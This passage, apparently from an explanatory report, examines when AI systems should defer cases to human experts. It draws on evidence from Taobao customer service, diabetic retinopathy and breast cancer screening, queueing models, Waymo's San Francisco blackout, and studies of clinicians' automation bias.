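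People avoid chatbots even when using one would shorten their expected wait. In a series of experiments, Kagan and colleagues let participants choose between waiting for a server who always succeeded and immediately seeing one who might fail and send them to the queue. Participants had to sit through the actual waits. They chose the immediate server less often than they would have if they had only wanted to save time, even when nothing identified that server as a bot. They disliked both the uncertain duration and the transfer itself. When the waits were long, knowing that the first server was a bot put them off further.

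An operator who counts only the minutes a customer waits will therefore probably underestimate the burden of a failed attempt. Some remedies are inexpensive. More participants chose the bot when they saw the average total wait for each option, and being open about what the bot could handle helped when waits were short. Kagan and colleagues also recommend a shorter wait for customers whose chatbot has failed. In their model of a moderately busy service, such measures cut staffing costs by up to 19.7%.

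### The Taobao experiment

The most detailed evidence on hand-offs in a working service comes from Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. They were remote gig workers who typically had about three chats open at once.

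Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to use an AI system and 345 to work without it. For the first two weeks of August, workers in both groups handled every chat themselves. From August 15 to 31, the AI answered standardized requests for the AI group, while each worker supervised the AI's chats and handled all other requests. The control group kept handling all chats themselves. Only 5.8% of the chats in the study were standardized requests. Wang and colleagues estimated the AI's effect by comparing how results changed in the two groups.

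A chat could pass from the AI to the worker supervising it in three ways. One algorithm looked for signs of frustration in the customer's wording and, if it found them, triggered what Wang and colleagues call an emotional escalation. Another checked whether the request had moved beyond what the AI could handle and, if so, triggered a technical escalation. Workers could also watch the AI's chats and step in on their own judgement. In all three cases, the worker then finished the chat.

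To see how each type turned out, Wang and colleagues paired 11,069 of the AI's chats with similar chats that control workers had handled from start to finish. They matched the chats on twelve variables, including the type of problem, the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's earlier record.

| Type of chat | Chats | Share | Duration | Repeat contacts within seven days | Rating (1 to 5) |
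|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 954 | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Started by the worker | 1,362 | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 3,874 | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Wang and colleagues estimated durations on a logarithmic scale and reported the coefficients as percentages, such as 19.1% for technical escalations. The table shows the actual percentage differences in duration, so 19.1% becomes 21%.

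Technical escalations took longer, but those customers were about as satisfied as customers served by a human throughout, and no more likely to come back with the same problem. After emotional escalations, customers were less satisfied and more likely to come back. Customers also gave much lower ratings when the AI handled the whole chat, but they didn't come back more often, so Wang and colleagues suspect the low ratings reflect the AI's manner rather than a failure to solve the problem. Only about one customer in six left a rating.

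The AI handed over 65% of these chats. In the randomized comparison, standardized chats still became about 15% shorter on average, because the ones the AI finished alone took roughly half as long as usual. Ratings for all standardized chats fell by 0.41 points. Repeat contacts did not clearly change in the main analysis, but they rose by 2.5 percentage points in an analysis by the hour instead of the day.

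### Why the emotional escalations went badly

Workers put less effort into the chats they received after a customer had become frustrated. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation. A language model that scored the transcripts rated workers as proactive in seeking information and offering solutions in 44% of these chats, compared with 58% after technical escalations. Their empathy scores were about the same. The model's ratings matched those of human raters on more than 90% of a sample for each measure.

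Wang and colleagues think workers made less effort because the chats seemed too far gone to fix. Pay may also have contributed. Workers could earn a quality bonus on other chats, but their pay for standardized ones seems to have depended only on volume, so they had little to lose by giving up on an angry customer. But the drop in effort was modest and probably explains only part of the poor results.

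Timing may matter more. Emotional escalations tended to come late in the chat, when the customer was already quite annoyed. Technical escalations and those that workers started came much earlier, and workers made a similar effort in both. This suggests that the algorithm should react to milder signs of frustration. Doing so would lead to more hand-offs, including some for customers whom the AI would have satisfied.

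The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the AI's overall effect. Alibaba randomized which workers got the AI, but not which chats escalated or when. Matching made the pairs similar at the start, but the emotional group by definition contains only chats that later went wrong, while many of the matched human-only chats presumably went smoothly. Some customers in the emotional group would have become frustrated with a human too, so part of the 0.93-point drop in ratings would probably have occurred without the AI. Likewise, workers may have stepped in early on the chats they thought they could save.

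### The gain on chats the AI never touched

Chats outside the AI's remit also improved. They became 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. Workers with the AI switched from these chats to others slightly less often and spent 6 seconds less away from each one. They had as many chats open at once as the control group, but some of those chats needed only supervision.

The gain per chat is small, but chats the AI never handled made up 94% of the total. If they last about as long as the others, roughly two thirds of the time saved came from them. Across all chats, duration fell by about 3%, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts. Supervising the AI thus seems to have freed more attention than its hand-offs took up. That might change if the AI handled half the chats instead of 6%, because each worker would have many more hand-offs.

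### A longer hand-off in the running example

The Taobao figures give a rough idea of how much a failed attempt could add to the review cost. Suppose every hand-off in the running example takes 19.1% longer, the figure Wang and colleagues quote for technical escalations, and all the added time is expert time. A review then costs about 9.5 units instead of 8, so the 200 reviews cost about 1,900 units and the daily total rises from 3,200 to about 3,500. With a 21% increase, a review costs about 9.7 units and the total is still about 3,500.

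This is an upper bound on the effect of longer chats, because the 21% covers the whole chat, including the customer's exchanges with the AI. Workers handled only about 65% of the exchanges in technical escalations, so they may well have spent less time on each of these chats than if they had handled it from the start. However, the bound excludes the time supervisors spend watching chats that never escalate, which an operator would have to add separately.

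The best division of cases stays the same. At 9.5 units per review the threshold is 90.5%, so bands C and D still go to the experts. If every hand-off took 50% longer, as the emotional escalations did, a review would cost 12 units and the daily total would be 4,000. The division still wouldn't change, because band C should stay with the AI only if a review costs more than 15 units. An operator with a perfect expert can therefore misjudge the length of a hand-off considerably and still divide the cases correctly, although the budget for experts will be wrong.

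### When partial automation is cheapest

Studies of medical screening compare the full cost of using AI alone, people alone or both together. *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme* (Xie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) modelled Singapore's screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, using data on 39,006 patients from 2015. In the partly automated version, the AI reads every photograph and a human grader checks the ones it flags as diseased.

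| Who reads the photographs | Cost per patient per year | Healthy patients correctly cleared |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human graders | $77 | 99.2% |
| AI alone | $66 | 81.8% |
| AI, with a human check of the cases it flags | $62 | 99.6% |

The costs come from Xie and colleagues. The shares of healthy patients correctly cleared come from *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2025). Of every 1,000 healthy patients, the AI alone would send 182 to a specialist unnecessarily, compared with 4 with a human check.

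Those needless visits cost more than the human check. Muoio reports in *AI-augmented diabetic retinopathy screening programs cheaper than human grading* that a grader needs about two minutes per case and that partial automation still cuts the cost of grading by 74%. The check can't help diseased patients whom the AI wrongly clears, because graders never see their photographs. The model assumes that all three methods find the same 89.9% of diseased patients.

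A better AI could change which of the two automated versions is cheaper, since their costs differ by only $4. *Artificial intelligence for telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening* finds that the automated system's false-alarm rate affects the cost difference most. Leigh and colleagues list a later study from Thailand in which Google's system correctly clears 98% of healthy patients. At that rate, the AI alone would send 20 of every 1,000 healthy patients to a specialist, and a human check would save much less. Graders' wages also affect the cost difference, so the result may not hold outside Singapore.

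Leigh and colleagues see potentially serious limitations in Xie and colleagues' study, including patent interests and the omission of long-term health and treatment costs. The study also counts costs to the health system but not what a visit costs the patient. In one study of rural China that Leigh and colleagues list, the AI reading and eye examination cost $3.08, while the patient's fare and lost income came to $3.76. Counting such costs would make needless referrals more expensive and strengthen the case for a human check.

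There is some evidence that patients are more likely to see a specialist when the AI gives them a result on the spot, perhaps because staff can then explain it and arrange the referral right away. Waiting for a remote grader could reduce this benefit, because patients with flagged photographs may go home without an answer, and they are the patients most likely to need treatment.

*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2026) has a similar result, based on a simulation of 10,000 women over 50 years. It compares the usual reading of each scan by two radiologists with reading by one radiologist and an AI as the second reader, and with reading by the AI alone. Pairing a radiologist with an AI still requires a radiologist for every scan, so it saves less human work than a system that defers only some cases.

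| Who reads the scan | Cost per scan (Singapore dollars) | False alarms | Missed cancers | Total cost compared with two radiologists |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two radiologists | 110.00 | 1,761 | 144 | – |
| One radiologist and AI | 97.50 | 1,225 | 131 | 316,000 lower |
| AI alone | 80.00 | 4,097 | 85 | 1.35 million higher |

Using the AI alone was the cheapest way to read scans, but it made the whole programme the most expensive, largely because false alarms lead to further scans and biopsies. It also missed the fewest cancers. Compared with the mixed version, each additional year of life in full health costs roughly 30,000 Singapore dollars. Goh and colleagues consider anything up to about 50,000 good value, so by their standard the AI alone would be worth the extra money. Their model includes the cost of false alarms but not the anxiety they cause, and its accuracy figures come from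 earlier validation studies, not from a screening programme that runs on AI alone.

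## What happens when there are too few experts?

When experts can't take every case worth deferring, the operator has to leave some with the AI or make them wait. The calculations so far have assumed that an expert is always available.

### A fixed daily limit

Suppose the experts in the running example are always right but can take only 100 cases a day. Without a limit, the operator would defer all 200 cases in bands C and D. A review saves 40 − 8 = 32 units in band D and 15 − 8 = 7 units in band C, so the experts should take all 80 cases from D and then 20 from C. The AI keeps the other 100 cases from C, at an expected cost of 1,500 units, and the daily total is 3,900.

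| Reviews available a day | Cases deferred | Daily cost | Saving from one more review |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | None | 6,600 | 32 |
| 50 | 50 from D | 5,000 | 32 |
| 80 | All of D | 4,040 | 7 |
| 100 | All of D, 20 from C | 3,900 | 7 |
| 200 | All of C and D | 3,200 | 0 |

The last column shows how much one more review would save. With room for 100 reviews, one more would save 7 units, so the operator should be willing to pay up to 7 units above the usual 8 for it, for instance as overtime. Beyond 200 reviews, extra capacity is worth nothing because the AI's answers in band B cost less than a review.

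The operator can also use the price to set the deferral threshold. Each review costs 8 units and uses a slot worth 7, so its full cost is 15, and Chow's rule gives a threshold of 1 − 15/100, or 85%. The AI's accuracy in band C is also 85%, so it makes no difference which 20 cases from C go to the experts. With only 50 slots, the full cost of a review is 40 and the threshold falls to 60%.

Whether a limit matters depends on how good the experts are. With the fallible experts described earlier, only band D was worth deferring. A limit of 100 would leave 20 slots unused, so raising it would bring no benefit.

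### Several experts with separate limits

One threshold isn't enough when experts have different strengths and each can take only so many cases. Suppose two fraud cases arrive and a specialist has time for only one. The specialist has a 95% chance of being right on either case, while a generalist has a 94% chance on the first and a 60% chance on the second. If each case in turn goes to the best person available, the specialist gets the first and the generalist gets the second, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the assignments raises the expected number to 1.89.

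The fraud detection system that Alves and colleagues built avoids this mistake by assigning a whole batch of cases at once. One model estimates the chance that the AI is right on each case, and another estimates the same chance for each analyst. A solver then searches for the assignment with the best expected result that keeps every analyst within their limit for that batch. The limits are used only in this last step, so the operator can change them from day to day without retraining the models.

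Alves and colleagues compared this with a method that sends each case to the highest-rated analyst who still has room. They weighted errors, counting a missed fraud as 1. Their system had a significantly lower weighted error total in five of six scenarios. In one of them, the total was 3.40 per 100 cases, compared with 3.63 for the other method and 4.0 for random assignment. The two methods also estimated the analysts' accuracy differently, so batch assignment may explain only part of the gap. In the sixth scenario, the system did no better than random assignment.

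The experiments used nine simulated analysts and limited the AI to deciding about as many cases as each of them. The experiments therefore test how well the system divides work among people, but provide little evidence of how much work it saves.

Limited capacity also affects how developers should train the AI. A model trained together with its deferral rule can concentrate on the cases it is likely to keep. Alves and colleagues warn that such a model will be weakest on the cases meant for experts, and it will have to answer some of those whenever experts are away. An operator whose staffing varies probably does better with a model that has learned from all the cases.

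Assigning cases in batches works only when the cases can wait. A bank can collect fraud alerts for an hour and then sort them, but a customer in a chat or a driverless car at a junction needs an answer before anyone knows what other cases will arrive.

### How waits grow near the limit

When cases arrive one at a time, an expert with enough hours in the day can still have a long queue. Suppose one expert clears an average of 10 cases an hour, and an average of λ cases arrive each hour. Under standard assumptions, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision, in hours, is

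W = 1 / (10 − λ).

| Arrivals an hour | Share of time the expert is busy | Average cases waiting or under review | Average time per case |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 80% | 4 | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 60 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 19 | 120 minutes |

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a constant average rate. It also assumes that review times average 6 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, so many reviews are short and a few are very long. The expert is assumed to take cases in order and keep working while any are waiting, and no customer gives up. The results are long-run averages. If the expert started the morning with an empty queue, customers would have shorter waits for many hours, because a long queue takes time to build.

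Queues form even when the expert has spare time overall, because the expert can't save idle minutes from a quiet spell for a busy one. Going from 9 to 9.5 arrivals an hour adds less than 6% to the work but doubles the average time from a case's arrival to its completion. At 10 arrivals an hour, which is all the expert can handle, the queue has no stable average length and tends to keep growing.

Queues are shorter when review times vary less. If every review took exactly 6 minutes, the average time per case at 9 arrivals an hour, including the wait, would fall from 60 minutes to 33. Sharing a queue helps about as much. If two experts took cases from one queue with 18 arrivals an hour, the average would be about 32 minutes, compared with 60 if each had a separate queue with 9 arrivals an hour. The same arithmetic applies to software agents that share one human supervisor.

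A deferred case also delays the cases behind it, and that added delay can be much longer than its own wait. With λ arrivals an hour, the system holds λ / (10 − λ) cases on average, so that many hours of delay build up each hour. A slight rise in the arrival rate increases this total by 10 / (10 − λ)² hours per extra case. At 8 arrivals an hour, each extra case adds 2.5 hours of delay. At 9, it adds 10 hours, only one of which is its own.

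Suppose the 8 units for a review in the running example exclude waiting, and each hour of delay costs the customer 1 unit. At 8 arrivals an hour, deferring one more case costs 10.5 units in total, so a band C case, which costs 15 units if the AI keeps it, should still go to the expert. At 9 arrivals an hour, deferring one more case costs 18 units, so the AI should keep the band C case. An operator who considered only the average wait at that rate would add 1 unit for delay instead of 10, and would defer too many cases.

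### A threshold that falls as the queue grows

An operator can do better than choose one threshold for the average queue, because the system can check how many cases are waiting before it defers another. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the best rule for a language model that shares a queue of experts. Time runs in rounds, and at most one query arrives in each. The cost of a round is

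c_hold × B + c_exp × A + c_e × (1 − A) × (1 − Y).

B is the number of queries already in the queue, and c_hold is the cost of keeping one there for a round. A is 1 if the system defers the new query and 0 if it gives the model's answer. Y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The review cost is c_exp, and the error cost is c_e. Experts are always right. When the queue reaches its maximum length, the model must answer.

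Let h be the chance that the model is right, given its confidence. The system should defer when

h < 1 − M(B) / c_e,

where M(B) is the review cost plus the expected increase in all future costs from adding one more query to a queue of length B. This is Chow's rule with a review cost that rises with the queue. M(B) also depends on how many rounds remain, and the system computes it by working backwards from the last round.

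In the paper's main tests, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each query in the queue costs 0.03 per round. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a query in each round. If reviews were instant, the threshold would be 75%. In the last round, no later queries can arrive, so only the new query's own expected wait lowers the threshold, to 69% if the queue is empty and to 35% if four queries are ahead of it. In earlier rounds the threshold is usually lower still, because a deferred query also delays later ones.

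Faster experts make the system more accurate, even with the same model. In a simulation with invented data, the model alone was right 68% of the time. When the experts had a 20% chance of finishing a query in each round, the system was right on 77% of queries. When the experts finished a query every round, the system was right on 99%. The average queue held less than one query in both cases. A short queue is poor evidence that there are enough experts, because the system may be keeping it short by answering doubtful queries itself.

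In content moderation, the AI can act at once and let a human correct it later. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts a month per reviewer. In their model, the AI immediately keeps or removes each post and also decides whether to queue it for review. Waiting for review causes a loss only when the AI was wrong, because a harmful post stays up or a harmless one stays down until a reviewer reverses the decision.

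Their rule sends a post to the queue when

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q.

Here, r is the expected loss per period if the AI decides alone, ℓ is how long the post would stay in circulation, Q is the number of similar posts already waiting, and β is a fixed weight. A post that qualifies when three others are waiting may not qualify when thirty are. The rule also gives priority to posts whose harm is hard to predict. These aren't always borderline posts, because a type of post that is harmless on average may include a few very harmful examples.

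Lykouris and Weng tested the queue-based rule in a simulation where the number of reviewers switched repeatedly between nine and two. One rival policy used the arrival rates and the number of reviewers at every moment, but not the length of the queue. Even with that information, its losses grew roughly in proportion to how long posts stayed up, while the queue-based rule's losses stayed close to the theoretical benchmark.

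### Learning when only experts reveal the right answer

These rules depend on how often the AI is right at each level of confidence, which may not be possible to measure directly once the system is in use. Nobody checks the answers the AI gives, so the system gets the correct answer (the label) only when it defers a case and an expert decides it, after the case has waited its turn. Each label therefore uses some of the expert capacity that the system is meant to save.

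A system that relies only on the results so far can therefore get stuck overestimating the model. Suppose the model happens to be right on the first few queries at some confidence level, though its true accuracy there is poor. The system stops deferring such queries, so it receives no more labels for them and can't correct its estimate. If the system instead underestimates the model, it keeps deferring, and the new labels raise the estimate.

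The algorithm by Saketos and colleagues therefore starts by assuming that the model is always wrong, then replaces that assumption with a cautious lower limit on the model's accuracy as labels come in. In a run of 100,000 queries, the limit is only about 50% after experts have checked 20 answers at a given confidence level and found them all right. It rises to 87% after 100 right answers out of 100. The algorithm still takes account of the queue, so it doesn't overload the experts to collect labels.

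Saketos and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder competition-style mathematics (NuminaMath) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA). The language model answered each question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the table shows the extra cost over 100,000 queries compared with a system given the model's true accuracy from the start. One unit is the cost of one wrong answer.

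| Method | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cautious estimates | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| Slightly less cautious estimates | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Slightly less cautious, but ignores the queue | 71 | 4,985 | 5,248 |
| Plain averages of the labels so far | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Takes the model's confidence at face value | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |

Ignoring the queue did the most harm on two of the three datasets, but little on school mathematics, where the model was right about 95% of the time and the queue was almost always empty. Plain averages did worse than cautious estimates on all three datasets, as expected given the trap.

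Using the model's confidence without correction worked fairly well on mathematics, where agreement between answers was a good guide to accuracy. It even beat the more cautious version of the algorithm on competition mathematics. It failed badly on medical questions, where the model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed, and below full agreement its accuracy barely changed with confidence. An operator with a few thousand labelled cases could discover this before launch and avoid much of the loss from learning it during use.

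An AI system that favours human review of uncertain cases may still not get the labels it needs. Lykouris and Weng simulated a moderation system with two types of post. The first type was harmful half the time and stayed in circulation for 10,000 periods. The second was harmful 95% of the time but stayed for only 1,000. The learning rule gave uncertain posts the benefit of the doubt, which favoured reviewing them. It still never obtained a review of the second type, because reviewers always worked on the longer queue, which held posts of the first type. The AI therefore never learned that the second type was harmful and left those posts up.

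Their remedy reserves a little review capacity for learning. When the AI is unsure whether a type of post is harmful on average, it can move one such post to the front of the queue. Only one post can hold this place at a time, so the extra reviews don't crowd out the rest. With this change, the AI quickly learned to remove the second type.

Both papers assume that reviewers are always right and that the kinds of cases stay the same over time. Saketos and colleagues also drew every query independently at random, so hard questions never came in waves.

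### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's remote assistants work like the shared pool of experts in these models. A car that meets an ambiguous situation sends a request, and the next free assistant with the right training answers it. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The assistants don't watch the cars continuously or drive them, and a car can reject their advice. It can also follow bad advice, as when one passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information.

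In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty, or one for every 43 cars. According to the letter, the company plans staffing from records of how often cars request help, broken down by city and time of day, and from the number of trips and miles it expects. This should work well on ordinary days. Assistants normally answer within seconds, which would be impossible if the pool were usually close to its limit.

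On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo (2026) described what followed in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride services in the state. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They sometimes also request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer.

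The first lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 pm Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation began to rise far above their usual volume, and assistants took longer to respond. Some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or call them back. It resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

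Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the Commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Emergency workers moved two cars by hand.

The figure of 1,593 overstates the number of cars stuck waiting for an answer at dark lights. Waymo says the count may include stops caused by heavy traffic, other drivers' erratic behaviour and ordinary road conditions. It also argues that nobody can be certain a car needed help without manually reviewing each stop. But this is the company's own account, and it doesn't give the number of requests or how long the cars waited for answers, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the assistant shortage from the effect of traffic.

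The backlog may have led to more requests for help. A car waiting for an answer blocks a lane, other cars have to find a way around it, and some of those may ask for help too. The simple queue formula assumes that the rate of new requests doesn't depend on how many are already waiting, so it would understate this kind of backlog.

Waymo staff now get an internal alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly rise, so they can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. Neither change adds assistants. Marking a blackout works somewhat like the falling threshold of Saketos and colleagues, since cars send fewer requests when assistants are scarce. But the cars also receive new information, so fewer requests don't have to mean a greater risk of error in each decision. At a junction,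 a wrong decision can injure someone.

Zoox, a robotaxi company, told Senator Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are in real time. When they are too busy, it can call in more assistants, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to riders. With fewer cars on the road, fewer hard cases arise, but Zoox also provides fewer rides.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether any of these companies has enough assistants. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all refused to disclose how often humans intervene. Waymo argues in its letter that the figure is a trade secret, and that the raw number of requests means little because the cars resolve most of them before anyone answers. The second point is a fair reason not to use requests to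 measure how well the cars drive. But to know whether there are enough assistants to handle another blackout, a regulator would need the number of requests in the busiest hours and the time assistants took to answer them.

### Hard cases can arrive together

The power cut created the same difficulty for hundreds of cars within a few hours. Hard cases often arrive together like this when they share a cause. A faulty software update sends many customers to the same chatbot, and a new type of fraud is hard for a bank's model to classify on every account it reaches. In these situations, the average deferral rate understates the staff an operator needs.

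Suppose the experts in the running example can take 250 cases a day and the system would defer an average of 200. If each of the day's 1,000 cases independently has a 20% chance of being hard, the number of hard cases will exceed 250 on fewer than one day in 10,000. Now suppose that nine days out of ten have 150 hard cases and the tenth has 650. The average is still 200, but on the tenth day the experts can't take 400 of the hard cases.

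If the tenth day's hard cases are the usual mix of bands C and D, 390 are from C and 260 are from D. The experts take 250 from D, which leaves the AI to answer the other 10 from D and all 390 from C. This costs 3,050 units more than if the experts could take every hard case.

Hiring enough permanent staff for the worst day would be wasteful here. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 6 of the 8 units a review costs are wages the operator owes whether or not a case arrives. Over ten days, one extra slot costs 60 units in wages. It is useful only on the tenth day, when it saves 13 units on a band C case or 38 on a band D case. The operator would do better to borrow staff from other work on bad days, or to find ways to reduce the number of hard cases.

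These remedies depend on noticing the surge early. On the day of the power cut, service was suspended nearly an hour after requests surged. An operator who tracks only a daily deferral rate would notice even later. Queue length and the number of requests with the same cause are better warning signs because both change within minutes.

Waymo has since had at least two more incidents involving several cars at once. On July 4, 2026, dozens became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). On November 18, the company paused its San Francisco service after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). It isn't clear whether a shortage of remote assistants contributed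 to either incident. More assistants might not have helped much, since they can't recharge cars or clear floodwater remotely.

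## Do experts decide well on the cases they are handed?

Even when an expert is immediately available, a hand-off is worthwhile only if the expert then decides well. Most estimates of how well experts decide come from simulations. Researchers collect a human answer and an AI answer to every case, then calculate what the combined accuracy would have been if a deferral rule had split the cases between them. This assumes that experts who know the AI has abstained decide just as they would without an AI. Learning-to-defer methods usually make the same assumption when they train on experts' past decisions.

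Experiments with hospital clinicians, wildlife photographs and galaxy images suggest that deferring a case can change how well the expert decides it, though not always for the worse. Even a small rise in the expert's error rate can remove the benefit of deferring. In the running example, the fallible expert gets 25% of band D cases wrong, so deferring one costs 8 + 25 = 33 units, compared with 40 if the AI keeps it. If the hand-off itself raised the expert's error rate to 32%, deferring would cost 8 + 32 = 40 units and save nothing.

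### Clinicians who knew the AI had abstained

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician read nine case descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which causes severe shortness of breath. The usual causes are heart failure, pneumonia and COPD, a long-term lung disease that narrows the airways. A patient can have several of these or none, so the clinicians judged whether each condition was present and whether to give the standard treatment for it. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the right answers.

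All the clinicians decided the first three cases without AI. For the other six, an AI model scored how likely each condition was. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead them. Before they could continue, these clinicians had to confirm that they understood the message, which meant that the AI might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

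The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose by hand which of the AI's 135 predictions to withhold. Only about 10% of the 28 they withheld were right, compared with 91% of the other 107. A real system wouldn't have the diagnoses, so it couldn't separate good predictions from bad ones nearly as well. But this design shows how people react to an abstention, separately from how well the system selects cases to withhold.

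The table shows how clinicians did on the conditions for which the AI's prediction was mostly wrong.

| | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI's prediction withheld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
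| Conditions wrongly diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Bad advice made clinicians less accurate, a sign of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong. Withholding the advice brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to its level without AI. Treatment accuracy recovered less, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval was 47% to 75% without AI and 40% to 69% with the advice withheld, and the difference is not statistically significant.

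However, clinicians made different mistakes when the AI abstained. They missed 35% more of the needed treatments than they did with no AI, a statistically significant increase. They also missed 18% more of the conditions, but that increase was not significant.

Accuracy can stay the same while the kind of error changes. Suppose clinicians make 200 diagnostic decisions, and the condition is present in 100 of them. At the rates in the table, clinicians without AI miss the condition 39 times and wrongly diagnose it 28 times. When the AI abstains, they miss it 46 times and wrongly diagnose it 21 times. The total is 67 errors either way. But if a missed condition counts as 190 and a false alarm as 10, as in the earlier example of unequal errors, the weighted total rises by 16%, from 7,690 to 8,950. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreating acute respiratory failure may be more harmful than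 overtreating it.

The researchers offer two possible explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish. Clinicians may have taken an abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Or the predictions that remained on the screen may have drawn their attention. For example, a clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and a deferral on pneumonia may treat the heart failure without looking for anything else.

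Experience with AI may help. When the AI abstained, the share of needed treatments that clinicians missed rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 who had never used a decision support tool in their practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. But the experienced group was older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference reliably.

The evidence for undertreatment has other weaknesses. Participants all began with the cases without AI, so tiredness or a change of pace could explain some of the difference from the later cases. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was diagnostic accuracy, which withholding bad predictions almost fully restored. The comparison between the two randomized groups, which doesn't depend on the order of the cases, suggests that withholding bad predictions prevented many unneeded treatments but left the number of missed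 treatments about the same.

On the 107 conditions where the AI was mostly right, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% for clinicians who saw every prediction and 83% for those who saw a selection. Across both sets of conditions, weighted by size, accuracy was roughly 73%, 75% and 77% respectively. Selective advice therefore worked best overall, at least with a selection mechanism that almost always detected when the AI was wrong.

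### What to tell the person who takes the case

An earlier paper, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), found that people do better when they know the AI has deferred. People had to say whether there was an animal in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Most such photographs are empty, because wind or heat can set off the camera. Animals can be hard to spot when they are far away or camouflaged.

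The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed them 80 photographs that an AI system had deferred. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI's guess was right on exactly half. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's guess and 20 with both. The researchers didn't tell participants that the AI had deferred all 80.

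| | AI's guess hidden | AI's guess shown |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

The table shows the share of correct answers. The two approximate figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report. People did best when they knew the AI had deferred but couldn't see its guess.

Seeing the AI's guess without a deferral notice lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on photographs the AI had misjudged, but raised it by only 5.1 points on those it had judged correctly. Photographs that were difficult for the AI tended to be difficult for people too. When the AI was right, most people already agreed with it, so its guess could change few answers. When it was wrong, people were often unsure, and they followed the AI more when they were less confident.

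A system that defers well will often run into this problem, because it hands over the cases where its guesses are least reliable. Its guesses may still help if people can tell when to trust them, or if people and the AI make different mistakes.

The reason the deferral notice helped is less clear. Bondi and colleagues think people inferred that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they didn't measure how long people took. If they are right, the benefit may fade in practice. The notice made some photographs stand out in the experiment because only half of them carried it, but every case in a real review queue would carry it.

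The two experiments don't necessarily contradict each other. In the wildlife study, each photograph had only one question, so a deferral left no other predictions to consider. In the hospital study, clinicians had to combine a deferral on one condition with visible predictions for others, which gave them more opportunity to misread it. Hiding all the predictions for a patient would avoid that confusion but also remove the good advice. Asking clinicians to record a decision on the deferred condition before they see the other predictions might work better, although neither study tried this.

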